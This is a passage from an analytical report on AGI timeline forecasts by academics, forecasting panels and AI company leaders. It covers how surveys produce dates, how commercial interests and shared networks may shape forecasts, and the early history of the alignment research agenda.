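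Studying sudden changes in funding or staff avoids this problem if the changes happen for reasons unrelated to the research. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of the 221 professors at North American universities who accepted industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, and of the students they left behind. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors four to six years before a class graduated reduced the number of AI entrepreneurs in that class by 13%.

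The four-to-six-year gap helps rule out the possibility that failing students drove the professors away. Gofman and Jin measured start-ups, not research, but researchers could apply their approach to papers. If a company cut all its academic grants because its share price had fallen, the cut would not depend on any one professor's results. Researchers could then check whether the professors who lost money changed their topics or became more critical of the company's products, compared with similar professors who never had any. If they kept their topics but trained smaller models, resources would be the better explanation.

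When a company ranks grant applications, researchers can compare professors just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups are much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant and not to which professors the company chose. Those differences could come from the company's influence or from the extra money, and giving the unsuccessful applicants equal public money would separate the two effects.

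No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used matching or a sudden funding change to test whether company money alters the conclusions of academic AI papers. To compare applicants just above and below a funding cut-off, researchers would have to ask the companies for their rankings and the names of rejected applicants.

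## What researchers forecast about AGI

On average, academic AI researchers expect AGI later than the heads of AI companies do. The difference is a decade or more on the usual measures, but it has shrunk since 2022, and some of it arises because people are forecasting different things. Researchers in a single survey gave dates 69 years apart for nearly the same event, depending on how the question was worded.

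### Four waves of one survey

The longest record of these forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, for which the team contacted 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys. For the 2023 survey, the team invited people who had published in six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

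AI Impacts published the newest wave in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before publication. The last row of the table uses figures from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results. Each date in the table is the year by which the combined answers give a 50% chance.

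| Answers collected | Venues | Respondents | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | All six | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | All six | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and her co-authors define the first event, "high-level machine intelligence", as the point when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to judge whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines, and to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. The definition is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it covers plumbing and surgery as well as desk work.

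The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. People who care a lot about AGI might be more likely to reply, and AI Impacts has links to the community that worries about it. Grace responds to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", the project pays people to take part, and only 10% of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and they tend to expect human-level machines sooner, so in that respect the sample leans towards later dates. This evidence makes it unlikely that a small group of believers produced the medians, though it doesn't rule out a bias that nobody measured.

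The respondents are conference authors, and not all of them are academics. In 2016, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both. According to Portfolio, staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in 2024 because their employers now publish less at these conferences. This makes the survey less representative of the whole field but somewhat more representative of academic opinion.

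The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although Abdalla and colleagues found that company authors spread quickly through language research in that period. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT came out. If company ties alone were shortening timelines, the shift would probably have started sooner.

### How the survey produces a year

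Nobody in the survey simply names a date for AGI. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each. The other half get three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each. Grace and her co-authors fit a smooth curve from the gamma family to each person's three points, so that Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the event has happened by year t. They average the curves of all N people,

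F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N,

and report the year in which F reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 100 years respectively, and each assumes the chance is the same in every year until it arrives. The average of their probability curves reaches 50% after about 23 years, while the median of their three dates is 20 years and the mean is about 43. All three are reasonable summaries of the group. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls, so the published year partly reflects the analysts' choices.

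The form of the question matters more. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The two forms are logically equivalent, yet the 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13-year fall since the previous survey. The fall was still real, because Grace and her co-authors also found it when they looked only at respondents who were asked for years.

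### The 69-year gap

A smaller group, chosen at random, forecast when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 their forecast was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task.

The occupations question produced a later date than the tasks question, but it should have produced the same date or an earlier one. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines are better and cheaper at every task, they should be better and cheaper at every occupation too. Respondents were assigned a question at random, so the two groups are unlikely to differ much in what they really think.

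Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, say that the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a long delay, but it is not what respondents read. The occupations question has the same instruction to think about feasibility and not adoption. Some people may have thought about adoption anyway. (RAND discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting of this report, with people directing and checking them.)

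Grace and her co-authors say they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only people who got the tasks question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the occupations question first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably makes people more cautious.

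Part of the gap may also come from the curve-fitting. The year 2116 was 93 years away in 2023, but people who gave probabilities for set dates were usually asked about dates no more than 50 years ahead. If someone thought full automation unlikely within 50 years, their forecast for later years came from the fitted curve.

The 2016 wave contains a similar contradiction. Respondents overall gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. AI research is one of those tasks, but the median forecast for automating the job of AI researcher was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America.

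Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind before they opened the email. Suppose one professor gets the tasks question, thinks of how fast chatbots have improved, and says 2045. Her colleague gets the occupations question, thinks of midwives, and says 2110. If they had swapped questionnaires, they might well have given each other's answers. The narrow confidence intervals around the published dates don't reflect this, because their width depends mainly on how many people answered.

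In the latest survey wave, researchers forecast 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, so people can cite the first date to argue that academics share the companies' timelines or the second to argue that they don't. Changes over time are better evidence than either date, because the wording of the questions has stayed almost the same. Between 2022 and 2024, the forecast for tasks became 18 years earlier and the forecast for occupations 66 years earlier, so researchers have moved closer to the companies' views on both questions.

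Changes in the forecasts are also hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved the date when machines could do every task 13 years earlier and the date when they could do every occupation 48 years earlier. But they moved 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, only one year earlier on average, and 11 of those moved later. Some of this difference arises because people who come to believe that progress is faster in general will shift distant dates more than near ones. The rest suggests that researchers don't base their AGI dates on what they expect machines to do in the next few years.

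### Doubts about scaling

People who deny that industry has captured academic AI research often cite a survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its panel on the future of AI research surveyed 475 researchers, and 76% of them said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, uses this as evidence that AGI is not near. He also co-wrote the paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues against AGI as a goal.

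The 76% figure measures opinion about method and doesn't imply any particular date for AGI. A researcher who thinks larger versions of today's models will never be enough, but expects somebody to invent the missing piece by 2029, would be among the 76%. One who thinks scaling will work but will need forty years of new chips and power stations would not, despite expecting AGI much later.

Some researchers think AGI already exists or will arrive soon, but also say it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together these groups make up 68 people, and 54 people (52.4%) said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at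 least 19 of the 103 must have given both answers. The sample is too small and too loosely chosen to represent the field, but it shows that researchers who doubt scaling don't necessarily expect AGI to arrive late.

The AAAI panel also found that 77% of respondents would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. This is a measure of priorities rather than timelines, and someone who expects AGI next year might agree most strongly. It does suggest that most of these researchers did not share OpenAI's central goal.

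### Expert panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, generalists with a strong prediction record. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May, reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. AGI here means a system better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

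These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists. Multiplying this by the 50% that the date represents gives

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

so the panel's probability of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.) By the definition of a timeline used for most other forecasts, the panel's date is therefore later than 2050. That is surprising next to the 2042 from AI Impacts, because the FRI definition leaves out physical work and should be easier to meet. The panel also had 16 more months of rapid progress to consider. Experts who join a forecasting panel may simply think about such questions differently from authors who spend a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire.

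*Introducing LEAP: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert on FRI's panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A commenter who had read the underlying report objected that FRI had probably misreported what the answers to this question meant.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public website where anyone can make predictions, expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026, their median forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a first general AI system. Sarma and colleagues write that the second type of question includes tests of robotics, and that forecasts of both types have fallen from about 50 years to about five. Metaculus users are volunteers, many of whom follow AI closely, and nobody has shown that they represent academics.

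### What company leaders say

Company leaders' dates are mostly earlier than any of these medians. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the most advanced AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek version of an article by that news agency.

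None of these forecasts is about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. A system could build its own successor and still be unable to install a kitchen. OpenAI's date is a target, and a company may set a target to motivate its staff. Salvaggio collects some of the executives' definitions of AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft describes one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. A professor could agree with Suleyman that such a system will exist by 2028 and still answer 2060 on an AI Impacts questionnaire.

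Forecasts about AI research itself are somewhat more comparable to Clark's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study from August 2025 in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years' worth of progress would soon happen in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. Clark gave a 60% chance to a different event, a machine that builds its successor, but both depend on AI taking over much of the research. Clark's estimate therefore suggests much more confidence than the experts had nine months earlier.

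People outside the companies also give very short timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all forecast in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR said it would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times.

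The average forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027. Most respondents did not think the companies' date was the most likely, but as a group they did not dismiss it.

### Comparing people by employer

The best test would ask academics and company staff the same question and compare their dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) come closest in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees worked at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and at universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees disagreed about timelines, and academics were more sceptical than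 company researchers that AI would improve itself explosively fast. With 25 hand-picked people, the interviews can show the direction of the difference but not its size.

The difference could mean that companies shape their employees' beliefs, that people who already hold those beliefs apply for jobs there, or that the employees have seen better models. In each case, academics have not simply adopted the company view. Portfolio reports a similar pattern for the FRI panel, whose median expert expects far less progress than the leaders of the main AI laboratories do.

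In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared its own staff with the US public. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The employees' views are clearly unusual, so such views aren't limited to chief executives. The study has no separate group of academics, so it can't show whether machine learning professors are closer to the staff or to the public.

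Where researchers studied has been a strong predictor of their forecasts. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that those who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task within 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Citations and seniority made no significant difference. The statistical model did not include employers. Any future comparison between employers should control for where people studied, because otherwise a company that hires many graduates from China could appear to have given them views they already held.

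### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it is a single event that most people agree has not happened. Forecasters can be scored only on narrower tasks. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that AI would match people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027. Chatbots could write a good school essay well before 2026, so the researchers' estimate for essays was too late.

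Respondents in the later waves forecast that AGI would arrive sooner than earlier respondents had, but they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks repeated from 2016. Grace and colleagues kept tasks on the list whether or not they thought machines had already managed them, so some people may have been giving future dates for things AI could already do. Others may have read the descriptions strictly, or learned that a task was harder than it looked.

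FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This supports the view that academics have been too slow to take the companies seriously. The general public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's questions, according to Portfolio.

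It is tempting to conclude that the experts' AGI date must be too late as well, and perhaps it is. But AI Now's objection to benchmarks still applies: they cover only clear questions with definite answers, while AGI on most definitions requires the other tasks too. If AGI needs n different abilities, and machines acquire them at times T₁ to Tₙ, then AGI arrives at

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

A forecast date for AGI depends on when machines are expected to gain the hardest ability. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to have 95 of 100 abilities by 2035 and the last five by 2060. If they have the 95 by 2027, her forecast for those was eight years too late, but 2060 could still be right for the last five. She could sensibly move that date somewhat earlier, since whatever produced the first 95 may help with the rest, but she can't work out how much earlier from the benchmark.

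High scores can also exaggerate what a system can do. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, and that test questions have turned up in training data. Developers work hard to improve the most closely watched scores. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI may automate AI research within a few years, but it also reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. It adds that systems that do well on benchmarks do not always make people more productive in real work.

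The companies' forecasts will be easier to check than the academics' because their dates are closer, but a single result will be weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Clark gave a 40% chance that no AI would be able to build its successor by the end of 2028, so that outcome would not prove him wrong. The AI Futures forecast for 2027 applies only if no government or company slows AI development.

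## How interests and communities shape AGI forecasts

Company leaders expect AGI earlier than most academics do, and they have more to gain from being believed. Forecasters of all kinds read one another's work, rely on the same data and often know each other. Either these interests or these ties could change the dates forecasters publish, even if the technology stays the same. Sociologists have studied similar effects in other industries since the 1990s.

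### How a promise becomes a requirement

The central claim of the sociology of expectations is that people turn promises about a technology into requirements. Van Lente developed this claim in *Promising technology* (1993) from three cases: a research project at the chemicals company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations shaped what the researchers worked on and protected the project. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes how a promise can attract the investment, talent and legitimacy it needs to come true.

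Nerlich (2017) explains in *Promises, promises, promises* that these sociologists use "promise" to mean a technology's apparent potential, not a commitment. By their usage, a scientist who writes that cooling the planet would be cheap and easy has made a promise, even if he never offered to do it and also warns of the dangers.

*Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes a cycle of promises and requirements. The rough outline below adds the response of competitors.

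1. Somebody describes, usually vaguely, what a technology could do.
2. The description attracts money and staff, who get a protected space to work in before they have results.
3. Competitors respond even if they have doubts, because they would lose badly if the promise came true.
4. The promise becomes more specific, and engineers now have to deliver it.

The cycle then repeats, and the gap between the promise and the actual work may shrink. Expectations can also collapse suddenly and later recover, as they have in information technology and biotechnology.

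OpenAI's forecasts can serve as a test case. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is the source for most of the events below, and the spending figure comes from Sarma and colleagues.

| Step | Documented | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. By January 2025 he was saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI | That he would have given later dates if he had had no money to raise |
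| Money and staff | In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, with AGI research as a stated aim | That investors paid for the forecast and not for ChatGPT's existing business |
| Rivals respond | Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing over $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure | That they did so because of AGI, and not to sell more ordinary AI services |
| Requirement | OpenAI and its partners planned Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, which President Trump endorsed | That the project needed the AGI forecast to go ahead |

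The events are all documented, but the claims about what caused them are conjecture. The order of events also doesn't fit the theory, because the partners announced Stargate in January 2025, three months before the funding round. The cycle could reasonably be said to have begun earlier, with Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI in January 2023, but if it can start at any point, almost any sequence of events will fit it. Showing that the forecast mattered would take evidence from the investors, such as what they asked about before they paid.

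### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

A forecast is performative if making it helps bring about or prevent what it predicts. The idea comes partly from economics, where people build markets to match the models that supposedly describe them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes AI risk scenarios for usually leaving out this effect.

Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an example. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was growing at a steady rate, and the semiconductor industry used that rate in its planning. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with that rate. Forecasts of AGI might similarly speed up its arrival by attracting money and talent. They might also delay it, if a government reads that AGI is two years away and restricts the companies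 developing it.

A forecast can affect its outcome and still be badly wrong. Suppose AGI would arrive in year N if nobody made any forecasts, and that a prominent forecast of year F shifts the arrival to

T = N + k(F − N),

where k is the strength of the effect. If N is 2040, F is 2030 and k is 0.3, AGI arrives in 2037. The forecast brought it forward three years and was seven years out. If k is −0.3, because the forecast alarmed regulators, AGI arrives in 2043. Only when k is 1 does every forecast come true. Moore's law may have come fairly close to that, because chipmakers could usually keep to the curve by spending more. Whether enough spending can produce AGI on schedule is one of the things the forecasters disagree about, and nobody knows k for AGI or even whether it is positive.

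### What company leaders' texts can show

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is a case of "deep hype". Unlike ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can show that the promise has failed and investors keep funding it. He bases this on statements and documents by Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the investor Marc Andreessen and others, which he sorted under nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about AGI itself (what the word means, what the technology would be for, when it will arrive and how it will make money), and five are about its effects on governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. He concludes that the vagueness helps people who want private companies rather than elected governments to control the technology.

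His account of vagueness is persuasive for promises such as "abundance", but several of the forecasts he quotes are quite specific. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 it could come as early as 2026, and Hassabis has said it will begin to happen in 2030. Anyone can check these dates within a few years, though people may disagree about what counts as AGI. Legg also made his forecast more than a decade before the largest funding rounds.

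Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, but he doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. He gives no rule for choosing his texts, some of which he says ChatGPT helped him find, so readers can't tell how many statements he left out. He also places an open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate, but by his own dates the letter came nearly eight weeks before it. At one point he writes that AGI is a fiction because it is not technically feasible, a claim the companies dispute.

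*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) closely compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (about 10,000), and finds the same four moves in both.

- **Self-exemption:** the writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous claims. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict that AI could double the human lifespan.
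- **Inevitability:** Altman puts the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, as though no company had decided to build anything.
- **Qualified acknowledgement:** each essay admits a risk and quickly explains why it will not matter much. Altman compares people who fear for their jobs to lamplighters, whose trade nobody misses.
- **Implied indispensability:** the essays describe a future that nobody can reach without companies like the writer's, while hardly mentioning the company.

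OpenAI and Anthropic compete and have reasons to sound different. Barkett therefore thinks they sound alike at least partly because of the position they share, not only because of their leaders' personalities or public relations. He grants that imitation and common market pressures may explain some of the similarity.

Even this modest conclusion is hard to support with a sample of two chief executives' essays. Two essays on the benefits of AI would probably have much in common whatever positions their authors held. Showing that the firms' position matters would require comparable essays by people in a different position, such as a professor who is equally hopeful about AI but works for no company. Barkett admits that he has no comparison case and suggests extending the work to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

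He also argues that Amodei's caveats don't really affect the forecast. But Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments and the need for data, and his main estimate is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. The essay would read the same whether Amodei reached that estimate by taking the limits seriously or started with it and added the limits to make it look respectable.

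Close reading generally has difficulty establishing motive, because a sincere believer and a cynical fundraiser can publish the same words. It also can't establish whether the forecast is accurate. Barkett says he isn't claiming that Altman and Amodei are wrong, and he says he has no evidence on whether readers believed them.

### Why forecasters agree

When many forecasters give similar dates, the agreement is convincing only to the extent that they reached it separately. If n forecasters are equally accurate and any two of their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth about as much as the average of

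n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 1.9. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

Sarma and colleagues say that AGI timelines have shortened across independent methods, and that this strengthens the signal. Later they warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. These claims are in tension, and the second deserves more weight than they give it.

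AGI forecasts are correlated partly because of who makes them. People who think AGI is centuries away rarely spend years modeling when it will arrive, and Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues count forecasting among the activities that built the AI safety community. The models are another source of correlation. Sarma and colleagues note that most influential models come from a single person or team, and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Many forecasts also rely on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, so an error in those measurements would affect all of these forecasts.

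Anchoring on published dates is harder to document. A forecaster who has just read that AGI will come in 2027 may feel cautious saying 2032, even though she would have said 2045 without seeing a date. Researchers could test this by showing a published date to half of a survey's respondents before asking for their own forecasts. But the effect can't be overwhelming, since Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

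Private information can lead a company's staff to agree on views that outsiders cannot assess. The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is in the laboratories' own records, such as logs of who or what wrote the code. Outsiders mostly have to rely on statements from staff who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. Even public tests may be less independent than they look. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.

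### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which companies automate AI research and progress then becomes very fast. A separate timelines forecast with its own model accompanied the scenario.

That June a critic who blogs as titotal objected that part of the model came close to assuming its conclusion. One version of it supposed that the length of task AI could complete would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all the doublings together take

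D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D.

If D is five months, AI can complete tasks of unlimited length after 50 months, no matter how short the tasks it could complete at the start. The assumption about acceleration therefore affected the date far more than any measurement of current systems did. Eli Lifland, a co-author, publicly accepted some of the criticisms and disputed others.

By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues see this as a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence. The critics may not have caused the change, since he had also seen several more months of AI progress. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, to which both men belong, again gave 2027, this time for a "superhuman AI researcher".

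These revisions don't look like simple self-interest. One forecaster announced a date three years later than the one in his own title, which he probably wouldn't have done if he cared only about attention. But the whole group moved its date to 2027 after a single METR estimate of Anthropic's pace, which METR considered very uncertain. Because the forecasters gave that date on the same grounds, their agreement is not much stronger evidence for it than one person's forecast would be.

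### Do short timelines serve companies?

The prospect of AGI brings in investors' money, an obvious benefit that AI Now stresses. The spending may then seem to confirm the forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe this circularity, in which the same firms make the boldest predictions and the largest investments. Spending of $300 billion a year suggests that executives are serious about AI, but a firm might still invest while doubting that AGI is near if being second would ruin it.

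Short timelines could also help laboratories recruit, because a student who expects the next three years to be decisive has a reason to join one now. The evidence for this is weaker. Anthropic's comparison of its staff with the public found that employees expected unusually fast progress, but did not show whether that expectation had led them to join the company.

Predicting that AGI is near can also work against a company's interests. A company that says AGI is near and dangerous invites regulation, and it may be embarrassed in front of investors if AGI doesn't arrive by the date it predicted. A company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation might do better to say that AGI is decades away, so laws can wait.

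In September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The proposal is some evidence against the view that company leaders talk about AGI only to raise money, because a slower pace would delay the products investors are paying for. It is not conclusive, since a firm near the front loses little from limits that also bind its rivals, and Anthropic committed unilaterally to inspection, not to a slower pace. Giving up a lot of revenue unilaterally would be better evidence of sincerity.

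Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. He and Amodei both run companies that benefit from high expectations of AI, yet they want different policies. That disagreement doesn't show that they expect AGI at different times.

Yann LeCun is a better counterexample on dates. In October 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and possibly much longer. He had argued since 2022 that language models lack the understanding of the world and the ability to plan that human-level AI requires. In September 2026 he still called such models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. Meta's heavy spending on AI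 evidently did not lead him to repeat the most optimistic forecasts. But LeCun has his own interest, because he has proposed a rival design that would look more attractive if language models reached a limit.

Companies benefit when people expect AI to become very valuable, and short timelines encourage that expectation. But this interest doesn't give them a reason to predict any particular year, and people who share it evidently reach different conclusions.

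### Separating interest from evidence

An umbrella seller who forecasts rain may well be right. His interest is a reason to learn less from his forecast, but no reason to expect sunshine. In terms of probability,

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if AGI is near) / P(statement if AGI is far).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, and a chief executive announces that it is. If she thinks he had a 95% chance of saying so if AGI were near and an 80% chance if it were not, her estimate should rise only to about 34%. If the announcement came instead from a researcher with nothing to sell, and she put those chances at 60% and 20%, her estimate should rise from 30% to about 56%.

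A popular test of whether fundraising shapes an AGI forecast is whether the date keeps receding, but an honest forecaster's date can recede too. If somebody believes that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in any given year, her median date is always about two years away until it arrives. Amodei's date has receded in a way that looks like fundraising but could also be honest. In October 2024 he said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027, and in January 2026 he spoke of AI at the level of Nobel laureates in one to two years. Sarma and colleagues say that he reaffirmed his timeline, but the date had slipped by roughly a year.

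The timing of revisions is more informative. Researchers could collect dated forecasts and check whether company leaders shorten theirs before funding rounds or after new public results. Since companies like to raise money just after good results, the study would also need forecasters with no stake in them. If both groups shorten their forecasts by the same amount in the same weeks, the results are a more likely cause than fundraising. Most of the conference authors whose timelines shortened after ChatGPT appeared did not work for the leading laboratories, which suggests that evidence, or at least publicity, accounted for much of the change.

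Another comparison is between people's forecasts before and after they change jobs. Kokotajlo kept his short timelines after leaving OpenAI, so his employer's interests can't fully explain them, although he now runs a forecasting group whose importance depends on AGI being fairly near. Internal planning documents would be better evidence, because they would show whether executives plan around the dates they announce.

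The evaluators Amodei proposed could help with the hardest case, where staff say they have seen something outsiders haven't. They would have to record their AGI timelines before entering the company and again after some months with its unreleased models and internal data. If their dates moved close to those of the staff, private information would explain much of the gap between companies and academics. If their dates didn't change, selection or interest would be the more likely explanation.

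## Who set the alignment research agenda

Writers, philosophers and donors made alignment a research subject before companies sold chatbots. Companies later decided which parts of it grew fastest, largely because one alignment technique made chatbots more useful. Universities supplied some of the early advocates and many of the methods, but most academics ignored the subject until a few years ago.

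### From essays to a technical agenda

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. I. J. Good raised the problem of controlling them in 1965, but neither man started a field. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He worked outside universities and published mostly online. Many prominent researchers say his writings, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, drew them into the field.

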